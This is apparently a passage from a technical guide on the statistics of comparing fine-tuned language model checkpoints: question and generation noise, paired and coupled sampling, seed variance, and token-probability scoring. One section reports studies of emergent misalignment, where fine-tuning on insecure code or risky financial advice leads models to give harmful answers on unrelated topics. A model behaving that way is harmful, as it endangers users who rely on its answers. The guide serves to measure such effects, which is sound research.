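One generation per question is nearly useless here. The difference in scores has a standard error of 7.1 points, so the better model would score lower in about 31% of comparisons. Only about 7% of comparisons would give a significant result, and roughly one in eight of those would favor the worse model.

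The example is close to the worst case, because p(1 − p) is largest at 0.5. If the average is still 50% but the p_i are spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 29 generations per question are enough. Detecting a rise from 90% to 93% on every question takes 14 generations per question. Since p(1 − p) never exceeds 1/4, an evaluator who knows nothing about the questions can use 3.9/δ² generations per model as a safe upper limit.

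Raising the power to 90% increases the number of generations needed in the example from 44 per question to 59. If the evaluator has already sampled the original model so often that its score is practically exact, the fine-tuned model needs only 22 per question. A developer who plans to compare many checkpoints with the original model may therefore benefit from sampling it heavily once.

Comparing many checkpoints makes a false alarm more likely, since each test has a 5% chance of one. The simplest remedy is to divide α by the number of tests. For ten checkpoints, this raises the requirement in the example to 74 generations per question. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired analysis to any number of models at once. Mandujano Reyes applied it to six open models on 1,497 questions, and argues that claims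 about how models rank need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

In the running example, every question gains exactly 3 points, so ω² is zero and 44 generations per question are also enough for generalized accuracy. Real gains vary between questions. If they average 3 points with a standard deviation of 10, benchmark accuracy still requires about 44 generations per question, but generalized accuracy requires about 330. If the standard deviation is above 10.7 points, no number of generations on these 100 questions is enough for generalized accuracy. With 200 questions and a standard deviation of 10, about 38 generations per question are enough, which is less than a quarter of the total for 100 questions.

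### How noisy real comparisons are

These calculations depend on ω² and g, which the evaluator has to estimate. Wang measured them for many tests with a method he calls all-pairs comparison. For each test, it takes the question-level grades of many models and compares every pair of models whose scores are within five standard errors of each other. It calculates the question noise, the generation noise and their total for each pair. Wang used millions of graded answers, including about 1,000 per question from each model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

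For two models of similar accuracy p, with one generation per question, the total variance of the difference on a question is about p(1 − p). An unpaired comparison has a variance of 2p(1 − p), so pairing typically halves it. As a rule of thumb, a paired difference has about the same standard error as either score alone.

Wang explains this with a model of question difficulty in which p_i follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution. This distribution puts most questions near 0 or 1, and the average of p_i(1 − p_i) is p(1 − p)/2. If two models have the same p_i on every question, their difference has no question noise, and their combined generation noise is p(1 − p). For the running example, this spread of difficulties would cut the requirement from 44 generations per question to 22.

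The table applies the rule to two models near 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems. Values are in percentage points. The last row is a best case that assumes no question noise.

| Comparison | Standard error | Smallest significant difference | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, K = 1 | 5.5 | 10.8 | 15.5 |
| Paired, K = 1 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 10.9 |
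| Paired, K = 10, no question noise | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

The rule has exceptions. Wang found that when models do little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test, the noise is closer to that of two models guessing independently. All his data come from tests that grade answers as right or wrong, and he did not correct for related questions.

At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, generation noise in paired comparisons was usually larger than question noise. More sampling can remove generation noise but not question noise. On SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test from the previous section, question noise was about a sixth of generation noise. In a comparison of training curves on that test, averaging the scores of five checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. Without question noise, it would have risen to 1.7 × √5, or 3.8. Averaging checkpoints assumes that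 accuracy changes little between them, and it measures a stretch of training instead of one model.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results from running 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. They ranked the models by score and compared each with the next one down on the same problems. In 12 of the 15 comparisons, they could not say with 95% confidence which model was better. They also ran every model with two prompts, and estimate that their design had less than 80% power to detect a prompt effect smaller than about 5 points. The same design would probably miss a small gain from fine-tuning.

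### Estimating question noise from a few generations

The variance of the measured gains overstates ω² because it includes the leftover generation noise mentioned in the previous section. Suppose fine-tuning changed nothing, every p_i is 0.5 for both models, and each model answers every question five times. The true gains are all zero, so ω² is zero. The measured gains still have a variance of 2 × 0.25/5 = 0.1, as if the true gains had a standard deviation of 32 points. An evaluator who used 0.1 as ω² in Miller's formula would conclude that 100 questions could not detect a gain below about 9 points with any number of generations, and might look for more questions when more generations would have been enough.

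Wang's small-K correction subtracts the leftover noise. If q_A and q_B are the shares of correct generations on a question,

ω² ≈ variance of the measured gains − average of [q_A(1 − q_A) + q_B(1 − q_B)] / (K − 1)

In the example, the bracket averages 0.4, and 0.4/4 = 0.1, so the estimate is correctly zero. The correction matters more for a comparison than for a single score, because pairing makes the true question noise so small that the leftover generation noise can be much larger.

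This correction is needed only when planning a test. After the test, the standard error calculated from the n differences should already include both kinds of noise, so it needs no adjustment.

The correction needs at least two generations per question, and Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three. When they ran such pilots on half their problems, the results predicted the ratio of the two kinds of noise on the other half almost as well as five runs did.

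### Giving both models the same luck

Pairing removes the noise that two models share because they answer the same questions. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to generation noise. A common way to sample a token is to add a separate random number to each token's log probability and pick the token with the highest total. Normally each model gets its own random numbers, but in coupled generation both get the same ones, which in practice means running them with the same random seed. This leaves each model's output distribution unchanged, so the expected difference between the models is also unchanged. Because a lucky draw now tends to help both models, the generation noise partly cancels when their scores are subtracted.

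The effect is largest for a true-or-false question with a one-token answer. If p rises from 0.50 to 0.53, every draw that makes the old model right also makes the new one right, and another 3% of draws make only the new one right. The variance of the difference falls from 0.499 to 0.029, so the running example would need about 250 generations per model instead of 4,350. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that for such questions the evaluator could skip sampling and read the probabilities directly.

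Their experiments show smaller savings. On multiple-choice questions in computer science, a comparison of Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters needed 40% fewer samples to reach an error of about 3.4 points. The saving reached 75% for more similar models, which would reduce the running example to about 11 generations per question, and was practically zero for very different ones. They report similar patterns on GSM8K and HumanEval, where answers are longer.

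Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect coupling to work well for fine-tuned versions of one base model, but the similar models in their main experiments were compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B. For a fine-tuned model, the number of generations that coupling saves probably depends on the length of the answers. Once the two models choose different tokens, they are continuing different texts, and the same random numbers no longer have the same effect. In one of the Qwen Pilot Team's comparisons, training left token probabilities almost unchanged at 98% of positions. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer still has about 20 positions where the two models might choose different tokens.

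Coupling requires no extra generations, so it is worth trying where the evaluator controls the sampling software and the models share a vocabulary. The evaluator then has to calculate the standard error from the differences between coupled answers, because the formulas for independent generations would overstate it.

### More questions or more generations?

The best number of generations per question depends on whether the evaluator can get more questions, and how easily. This is why Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, can prove that one generation per question is the best use of a fixed number of generations, while Miller and Wang recommend several.

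If new questions are free and the aim is to measure generalized accuracy, one generation per question is best, for the reason given in the previous section. If the set of questions is fixed, the only way to reduce the noise is to use more generations per question.

Most evaluators are somewhere in between, because they can get more questions but have to pay for them. Let g stand for g_A + g_B, and suppose that a new question costs c_q and one generation from each model costs c_g. For a given budget, the variance is proportional to

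(ω² + g/K) × (c_q + K·c_g)

Multiplied out, this has one term that grows with K, ω²·c_g·K, and one that shrinks, g·c_q/K. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best number of generations per question:

K* = √((c_q/c_g) × (g/ω²))

Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe derive this formula for the score of a single model, as do Zhou and colleagues. In the programming data of Zhou and colleagues, generation noise was 0.28 times question noise, so K* was 0.53 times the square root of the cost ratio. Five generations per problem would be ideal if a new problem cost as much as 88 generations. They calculate that repeated generations are worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 generations, where K* passes 1. But K has to be a whole number, and a second generation lowers the variance for the same budget only when a problem costs more than about 7 generations.

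The models in that study ran at temperature 0.3, and on about 80% of the problems a model either passed or failed all five times, so there was little generation noise to remove. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe ran Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 1 and found that generation noise was 1.3 times question noise on GSM8K and 1.1 times on AIME, a mathematics competition. They graded each answer by whether it matched the answer the model had favoured in a pilot, not by whether it was correct, so the ratios for accuracy may differ.

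All these ratios describe single scores. A paired comparison has a higher ratio, because pairing removes much of the question noise and none of the generation noise. If generation noise has six times the variance of question noise, K* is 2.4 times the square root of the cost ratio. At a cost ratio of 88, the best K is 23 instead of 5. An evaluator who took the ratio from single-model data would use too many questions and sample each one too few times.

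The exact number of generations rarely matters much. Zhou and colleagues calculate that using five generations widens the confidence interval by 1.3% when the best number is about 16, and by 9% when the best number is between one and two.

Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, tested the trade-off on a real comparison between two versions of a system that searches the web before it answers. One version plans four searches in advance, and the other uses the results of earlier searches to plan later ones. An evaluator can repeat the whole search for a question, or only the final answer, which the model writes after reading the documents found. Ning, Li and Kong tried three ways of using about 34 million tokens. Standard errors are in points of F1, which measures the word overlap between the given answer and the correct one.

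| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

The design with the most questions had a standard error 33% lower than the design with five answers per search and 12.6% lower than the design with three searches. Even with that design, the comparison was inconclusive, because the adaptive method scored 1.7 points higher with a 95% interval from −0.3 to +3.7.

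The options are harder to rank by money than by tokens, because more questions require more searches, and a search engine may charge for each one. Ning and colleagues calculated costs from recorded fees and search prices of up to $1 per 1,000 requests. At those prices, more questions were still better value than more searches per question. The data did not show whether more questions were better value than more answers per search at any of those prices. They also tried temperature 0 for the final answers, with the documents held fixed. Repeated answers disagreed 3.4% of the time, down from 14.3%, but the standard error of the comparison stayed practically the same.

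On a fixed set, the evaluator can still choose which questions to repeat. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes Neyman allocation, a method from survey sampling. The evaluator samples every question a few times, estimates the standard deviation of its grades, and divides the remaining generations among the questions in proportion to these estimates. This saves nothing in the running example, because all the questions are equally noisy. It would save at most 7.5% of the generations if p_i were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and up to 80% if four fifths of the questions had p_i of exactly 0 or 1 and the rest had 0.5. But a few samples can't reliably show that p_i is 0 or 1. A model with p_i = 0.9 on a question gets five out of five right 59% of the time. That question would then get no more generations, even though fine-tuning might have changed its p_i.

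Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, repeat runs mainly to find out how precise a score is. In their main example, an evaluator wants the average result of five runs on each of 880 programming tasks but can make only 1,100 of those 4,400 runs. The method runs every task once and a random 220 of them twice. If the two runs of a task seldom disagree, the skipped runs probably would not have changed the score much, so the confidence interval can be narrow. Compared with picking 1,100 of the 4,400 runs at random, this method gave narrower intervals on average for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The interval's guarantee covers the average of the 4,400 planned runs, so it applies to expected correctness only as far as five runs per task represent it.

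## Does a difference between two checkpoints show what the fine-tuning method does?

A difference between two checkpoints does not by itself show what the fine-tuning method does. Even unlimited generations would show only that those two checkpoints differ. A second run of the same method would produce another checkpoint, and a claim about the method is about the average over such runs.

Runs differ because training uses random numbers, which software generates from a starting value called the seed. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, the seed determines the initial values of some added weights and the order of the examples. In reinforcement learning, it also affects which answers the model samples and learns from.

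Fixing one source of randomness may not reduce the variation between training runs by much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes small models trained from scratch, five for each choice of what to randomize. The final loss (the error that training reduces) had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied.

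### Adding training runs to the variance

Suppose that expected correctness varies between runs of a method with standard deviation τ, and that generation noise gives each run's score a standard error of s. If an evaluator trains R checkpoints with each of two methods and compares the averages,

variance of the difference = 2 × (τ² + s²) / R

The number of generations per question, K, affects only s. For example, let τ be 2 points and s be 1 point:

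| Runs per method | Generations per run | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | as planned | 3.2 |
| 1 | 10 times as many | 2.9 |
| 1 | no limit | 2.8 |
| 5 | one fifth as many | 1.9 |
| 5 | as planned | 1.4 |

Dividing the planned generations among five runs is much better than sampling ten times as many from one run, though it requires more training. With one run per method, the evaluator also cannot estimate τ, so an error bar calculated from the grades does not include it.

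In a before-and-after comparison, the original model is a single fixed checkpoint, so τ² is added only once. With one fine-tuning run, the standard error in the example is √(4 + 1 + 1), or 2.4 points. The standard error for generalized accuracy also includes question noise, which more runs do not remove.

### Repeated runs can disagree about the winner

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a variant called Cue-GRPO. The experimenters trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each algorithm and sampled 256 answers to each problem in a competition mathematics set. The table shows the chance of a correct first answer, in percent.

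| Seed | GRPO | Cue-GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4 | 8.3 | −0.1 |
| 42 | 7.6 | 8.6 | +1.0 |
| 123 | 8.7 | 8.2 | −0.5 |

The reported percentages are consistent with a test of 90 problems, in which case generation noise gives each difference a standard error of at most 0.26 points. A developer who ran only seed 42, the main experiment, would see a gain of about four standard errors, but one who ran only seed 123 would see a loss of about two. The average over the three seeds is a gain of 0.1 points with a standard error of 0.45, which is no evidence that either algorithm gives better first answers. However, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts was 2.3 to 4.4 points higher with Cue-GRPO for every seed.

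In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward had effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on a behavioural measure called the dependence gap. Each effect was statistically significant for its own checkpoint, but one was negative. Runs with a rival reward had effects of +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Their average is 0.056 higher, but the standard error of that difference is 0.054 when it includes the spread between runs.

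Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. When accuracy would not improve, they built five more training sets before checking how much the seed mattered. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the checkpoints scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a test of 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured. They used greedy decoding, so random sampling of answers did not cause the gap. The low-scoring checkpoint did much worse on logic questions (35.6%, against 56.2% and 54.0%) and left out the requested answer line 41% of the time.

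From the standard deviation of 4.4 points, they calculate that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 runs per method, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. These numbers are very uncertain because the standard deviation comes from only three runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is from about half the estimate to six times it, so detecting the larger effect could take anywhere from 3 runs to about 400. The three scores, two near 76 and one near 69, also look more like results from a method that occasionally fails than like draws from a bell curve.

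### How large the spread usually is

Most of the other spreads that researchers have measured are smaller. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares two reinforcement-learning algorithms, GRPO and VEPO, on mathematics. *WinDOM* (2026) covers finding items on a computer screen, and *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) covers trivia questions. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) compares LoRA with an experimental method called ART, and *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) uses older tests of language understanding. The largest of these experiments, with about 240 training runs, is by Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*

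| Source | Training | Runs | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* | Plain supervised fine-tuning | 3 | 0.1 |
| | OP-SFT + KΔ-FT, a combined method | 4 | 1.6 |
| *WinDOM* | Reinforcement learning | 3 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | Reinforcement learning, average of six tests | 3 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Li | Several algorithms, GSM8K | 2 to 5 | 0.2 to 2.3 |
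| *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* | LoRA, four tasks | 3 | 0.9 to 1.6 |
| | ART, one task | 3 | 7.4 |
| *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* | Fine-tuning, least stable task | 5 | 4.3 |

(The *WinDOM* figures follow from the reported ranges, and the last figure from a reported variance.)

A spread measured for one method may not hold for another, even on the same test, as the two trivia results show. This matters for projects too large to repeat every run. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports an error margin of ±0.02, or 2 percentage points, on the performance a recipe would eventually reach, based on three runs of that recipe. Using such a margin to judge single runs of other recipes is better than ignoring the variation between runs, but it assumes that those recipes are equally stable.

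Li did five training runs for each of 20 variants of DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. After correction for 19 comparisons, no variant was significantly better than plain DPO on GSM8K. The top variant scored 4.1 points higher than plain DPO, a difference of 3.9 standard errors. The p-value was 0.013, because the t-test accounts for the error in estimating a standard deviation from five runs. If the standard error were known exactly, the p-value would be about 0.0001.

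Li also found that some supposedly independent runs were identical, because the software did not pass the seed to the component that shuffles the examples. A standard deviation of exactly zero between training runs is therefore a reason to check the code.

Running many seeds still tests a method on only one base model and one data set. SimPO, a DPO variant, scored 15.7 points below supervised fine-tuning on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but 9.4 points above it on one with 7 billion. Li has no usable estimate of seed variance for the larger model, but the reversal is far larger than the spread between seeds at smaller sizes.

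### Training variance or evaluation noise?

When an evaluator scores repeated training runs by sampling, the variance of the scores estimates τ² + s², where τ² is the variance from training and s² is the variance from generation noise. Subtracting an estimate of s² gives an estimate of τ².

In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Language Models with Context Selection and Target Weighting*, Mualem, Pastor-Pérez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models with five methods and three seeds each. These models fill in several tokens at once instead of generating text from left to right. AIME24 contains the 30 AIME problems from 2024, and the researchers counted how many each model solved at least once in 16 attempts, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

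The highest-scoring method differed between base models. Two older methods, CART and LIFT, tied at 12.2% on the first, CART led with 14.4% on the second, and the new method, GoldiMask-D, led with 13.3% on the third. GoldiMask-D's standard deviation on that third model was 6.7 points, or two problems. At a score of 13.3%, chance in which problems a model solves could alone produce a standard deviation of up to 6.2 points. These results are not enough to rank the methods, or even to show that the runs differed in expected correctness. On four other tests, where the team used greedy decoding, the average scores varied much less between seeds, usually by 1 point or less.

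Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, also report large variation between seeds, but their seeds affect only sampling. They scored nine checkpoints 20 times each and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Because the checkpoints were fixed, all of this variation is evaluation noise. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, since independent sampling on 30 questions cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points.

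They then rescored other teams' published models, which were trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning. Averaged over ten runs on AIME24, the original scored 28.7%, three models called Open-RS scored between 28.9% and 31.3%, and DeepScaleR scored 37.0%. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that most of these models are no real improvement on the original, which repeated scoring can establish. They also suggest that the field lacks a reliable recipe for reinforcement learning. The evidence for that is weaker because it includes only one checkpoint from each recipe, although disappointing results from several similar recipes give it some support.

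Clear labels prevent confusion between evaluation seeds and training seeds. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) states beside its table that the standard deviations describe variation from evaluation sampling, not variation between independent training runs.

Measuring token probabilities instead of sampling text removes generation noise. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, on sentences that favoured one of two grammatical forms for ten verbs. For example, the two forms for "donate" are "donated the books to the library" and "donated the library the books". They measured surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability, and calculated how much it differed between the forms. Over five seeds, fine-tuning increased this difference by an average of 0.73 bits (standard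 deviation 0.07, range 0.66 to 0.84). All of that spread comes from training. The effect varied far more between verbs, with a standard deviation of about 0.44 bits (calculated from the reported effect size), so adding verbs would improve the estimate more than adding seeds.

### A behaviour that appears in some runs

Fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds. A judge model graded 720 answers from each fine-tuned model on a scale from 0 to 10. Two models were significantly more misaligned after insecure code with both seeds, three with only one seed, and seven with neither.

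A significant result with one seed and an insignificant one with the other does not prove that the runs differ. For Llama-3.1-70B, the effects were 0.99 (not significant) and 2.06 (significant). If both had about the same standard error, the reported significance levels imply that the difference between them was only 1.2 to 1.5 times its own standard error. In all three models where only one seed gave a significant result, both effects had the same sign. The step at which misalignment appeared also varied between seeds. In Qwen3-235B, it had not yet appeared at step 24 of 40 with one seed, while with the other the last safe checkpoint was at step 12.

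Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for training schedules that would teach a model to give risky financial advice just as well while causing less general misalignment. They recorded the largest difference in alignment between any two runs where the better-aligned run also had the lower training loss. Picking the largest of many noisy differences exaggerates the real difference. The recorded difference shrank steadily as they graded more answers, so much of the apparent advantage was evaluation noise.

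Fine-tuning results can vary with the training data as well as the seed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Repeated runs on one data set would not reveal this sensitivity.

### Getting more from a few runs

Using the same seeds for both methods can make a comparison more precise, as using the same questions does. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, VEPO beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. These gains have a standard deviation of 0.17 points, compared with the 0.76 expected from the two algorithms' separate spreads. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points. Three runs were enough here because the effect was large and stable. Shared seeds don't always help. In the Cue-GRPO experiment, the differences varied slightly more than they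 would have with unrelated seeds.

Averaging several checkpoints from one run can't replace new runs, because those checkpoints share a seed. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) proposes the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples both runs and questions to combine the uncertainty from each. With only three runs, simple resampling understates the variance between runs by a third.

### When one run is enough

A company deciding whether to release a particular fine-tuned model only needs to know about that model, so the formulas for generations and questions in the previous section are enough. The between-run variance matters when the company retrains the model or recommends the method to others.

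One run per condition can also be convincing if the effect is far larger than any plausible variation between runs. In *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a fine-tuned tutoring model failed in the same way in 100% of cases. The experimenters trained only once at each LoRA size, but the failure occurred at every size and on 200 new cases. The paper acknowledges that small differences between the sizes could be due to chance.

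Developers sometimes train several checkpoints and release the one with the best score. With τ = 2 and s = 1, the best of five would score about 2.6 points above the method's average, but its expected correctness would be only about 2.1 points above. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on a fresh set of generations removes this half-point bias. The new score is a fair estimate of the released model's expected correctness, but it still overstates the method's average by about 2 points.

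## When can token probabilities replace sampled answers?

For questions with very short answers, an evaluator can calculate p_i from the model's token probabilities instead of estimating it from repeated samples. This removes generation noise completely. But the result is wrong if the model would actually write something else, such as "Sure, the answer is B" when the calculation expects only a letter.

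### Answers of one token

If a prompt makes the model answer every multiple-choice question with a single letter, the probability that a generation is correct is the probability of the correct letter. The model computes this in one forward pass, a single run of the network over the prompt. In the running example of 100 questions, where every p_i rises from 0.50 to 0.53, 100 forward passes per model replace about 4,350 generations. They give the exact change of 3 percentage points on those questions, so benchmark accuracy has no standard error.

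In the earlier example with p_i spread evenly between 0 and 1, Miller calculates that using token probabilities cuts variance by the full two-thirds, a limit that repeated sampling only approaches. The remaining third is question noise, which only more questions can reduce.

Token probabilities help more in a paired comparison, because pairing has already removed most of the question noise. If the four toy questions from the first section had one-token answers, token probabilities would reduce the variance per question from 0.345 to 0.005, and the standard error of the change from 29 points to 3.5.

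Planning also becomes easier because the variance of the n exact gains estimates ω² directly, without a small-K correction. If the gains in the running example averaged 3 points with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error for generalized accuracy would be 1 point.

### Short answers

For an answer of several tokens, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of each token given the ones before it, then adds up the probabilities of all the answers the grader would accept. Suppose the correct answer is 17 and the model writes numbers digit by digit. If the first digit is 1 with probability 0.6 and the next is 7 with probability 0.7, the probability of "17" is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the grader also accepts "seventeen", which has a probability of 0.05, then p_i is 0.42 + 0.05 = 0.47.

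This assumes that the model always stops after the 7. If it carries on 10% of the time, perhaps to write 170 or 17.5, the digits contribute only 0.42 × 0.9, or about 0.38. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, includes the probability of stopping in exact calculations for 18 families of open models, which had to pick a random whole number from a given range. Leaving it out can cause large errors. When Mistral-7B-Instruct had to choose a number from 1 to 5, its first token was 3 with probability 0.797, but it almost never stopped there, and the total probability of all answers containing only a number was below 0.00005. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on whether the grader accepts a number followed by more text.

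Ansari checked the method against 5,000 sampled answers from Qwen3-0.6B. The calculated probability of a bare valid number was 15.0%, and 14.4% of the sampled answers were bare valid numbers. That share has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so chance can explain the gap. The check covers only one model in one setting.

The same text can also be split into tokens in different ways, which complicates the calculation. A model may write 17 as one token or two, and with or without a space in front. Ansari scored each number with and without the space, which takes at most 200 forward passes for the numbers from 1 to 100, but left out unusual splits. Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, explain that the number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, and that no efficient method for adding up their probabilities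 is known. Leaving out unusual splits rarely matters much for short answers, since most of the probability belongs to the split that the model's own tokenizer produces.

The total probability of any subset of the accepted answers is a lower bound on p_i, and one minus the total probability of any set of wrong answers is an upper bound. If the accepted answers that the evaluator has scored add up to 0.47 and the wrong ones to 0.48, p_i lies between 0.47 and 0.52. For long answers, these bounds are too wide to be useful.

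### When an interface returns only the most likely tokens

Anyone who runs an open model can read the probability of every token. Commercial services usually return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, or for none. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. They collected probabilities for the top 5 tokens from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, the top 8 from Grok 4.1 and the top 20 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They left out Claude because it provides no token probabilities.

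When a service lists only the most likely tokens, we know the exact probabilities of those tokens and can bound the rest. Suppose it returns B (0.70), C (0.15), "The" (0.08), A (0.04) and "I" (0.01), and the correct option is D. D's probability is at most 0.01, the smallest value on the list. If D appears on the list at 0.04 after fine-tuning, the gain on this question is between 3 and 4 percentage points.

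Averaged over a test, such gaps are often negligible. If the correct option is missing from the list on a tenth of the questions, and its probability is at most 0.01 each time, the evaluator knows expected correctness to within 0.1 percentage points. In Wasson and colleagues' experiment, the two possible answers together held on average at least 98.9% of the probability in each of the four commercially served models, so the short lists had little effect. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, reports that the answer letters were consistently among GPT-4o's top 20 tokens.

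Some evaluators estimate the missing probabilities. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) divides the leftover probability equally among the missing options, but acknowledges that this does not bound any option's true probability. Reporting the range of possible values is safer when the gain from fine-tuning may be small.

Short lists are a bigger problem when answers have several tokens. A service usually returns alternatives only for each token in the answer the model wrote. If the model wrote 23, the evaluator can see what else might have followed the 2, but not what would have followed a 1. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, reconstructed choices between 0 and 30 from top-5 lists, including lists from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. When the valid answers on the lists had a total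 probability below 0.90, they excluded the case from analyses that require the full distribution. In a comparison before and after fine-tuning, this rule would tend to remove the questions on which the model is least certain, where fine-tuning may well have its largest effects.

### Matching the sampling settings

Token probabilities have to be computed at the temperature at which people will run the model, because the effect of fine-tuning depends on it. If the questions in the running example are true-or-false, a rise from 0.50 to 0.53 at temperature 1 (3.0 points) becomes a rise to 0.543 at temperature 0.7 (4.3 points) and to 0.56 at temperature 0.5 (6.0 points).

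Some services adjust the token probabilities they return for temperature and others do not, so the evaluator has to check. Wasson and colleagues avoided the problem by setting the temperature to 1, where the adjustment has no effect. The evaluator can also rescale the probabilities later, but this requires a sum over the whole vocabulary, so a list of the top few tokens gives only an approximation.

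For answers longer than one token, the temperature adjustment applies to each token, not to the answer as a whole. Suppose a model can answer 17, 13 or 20. Its first token is 1 (probability 0.6) or 2 (0.4). After a 1, the next token is 7 (0.7) or 3 (0.3), and after a 2 it is always 0. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the 1 rises to 0.69 and that of the 7 to 0.84, so the probability of 17 is 0.58. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the complete answers (0.42, 0.18 and 0.40) would incorrectly give 0.48.

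Top-p sampling also changes the answer probabilities. Ansari found that when models picked numbers from 1 to 30 at temperature 1, a top-p threshold of 0.95 typically shifted 3.5% of the probability from some answers to others, and at most 8.2%. The typical shift is slightly larger than the gain in the running example. An evaluator can try several settings with little extra compute by saving the model's raw outputs from one forward pass and applying each setting to them, as Ansari did for 29 combinations.

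### Three scores called accuracy

Papers that use token probabilities report at least three different scores, sometimes all under the name of accuracy. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, a study of how to choose training data, define them side by side:

- Correct-option probability is the average probability of the correct option, out of everything the model could write.
- Renormalised probability is the average after dividing by the total probability of the listed options, so that the options add up to 1.
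- Top-ranked accuracy is the share of questions on which the correct option is more probable than any other listed option.

The table gives an example with one question and four options.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Most probable wrong option | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Other two options together | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Any other text | 0.40 | 0.10 |
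| **Correct-option probability** | 30% | 45% |
| **Renormalised probability** | 50% | 50% |
| **Top-ranked accuracy** | 100% | 100% |

Here fine-tuning taught the model to reply with an option, but did not make it better at choosing between the options. If the grader accepts only a bare option, expected correctness rises by 15 points, and correct-option probability is the only measure that captures the increase. If software forces the model to choose one of the four options, the renormalised figure is the right measure, and it has not changed. If the software also always takes the most probable option, top-ranked accuracy is the right measure.

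Like greedy accuracy, top-ranked accuracy can stay the same when the choice itself improves. In the running example, if several wrong options share the remaining probability, the correct option ranks first at a probability of either 0.50 or 0.53, so the score is 100% both times.

Real models can change this much without any change in rank. Ansari found that Qwen3-8B's top-ranked number between 1 and 30 was 17 both before and after instruction tuning (fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests). But 17's share of the valid answers rose from 20% to 96%. If 17 had been the correct answer to a question, top-ranked accuracy would have stayed at 100% while expected correctness rose by at least 75 percentage points. The two versions were given prompts in different formats, which may explain part of the shift.

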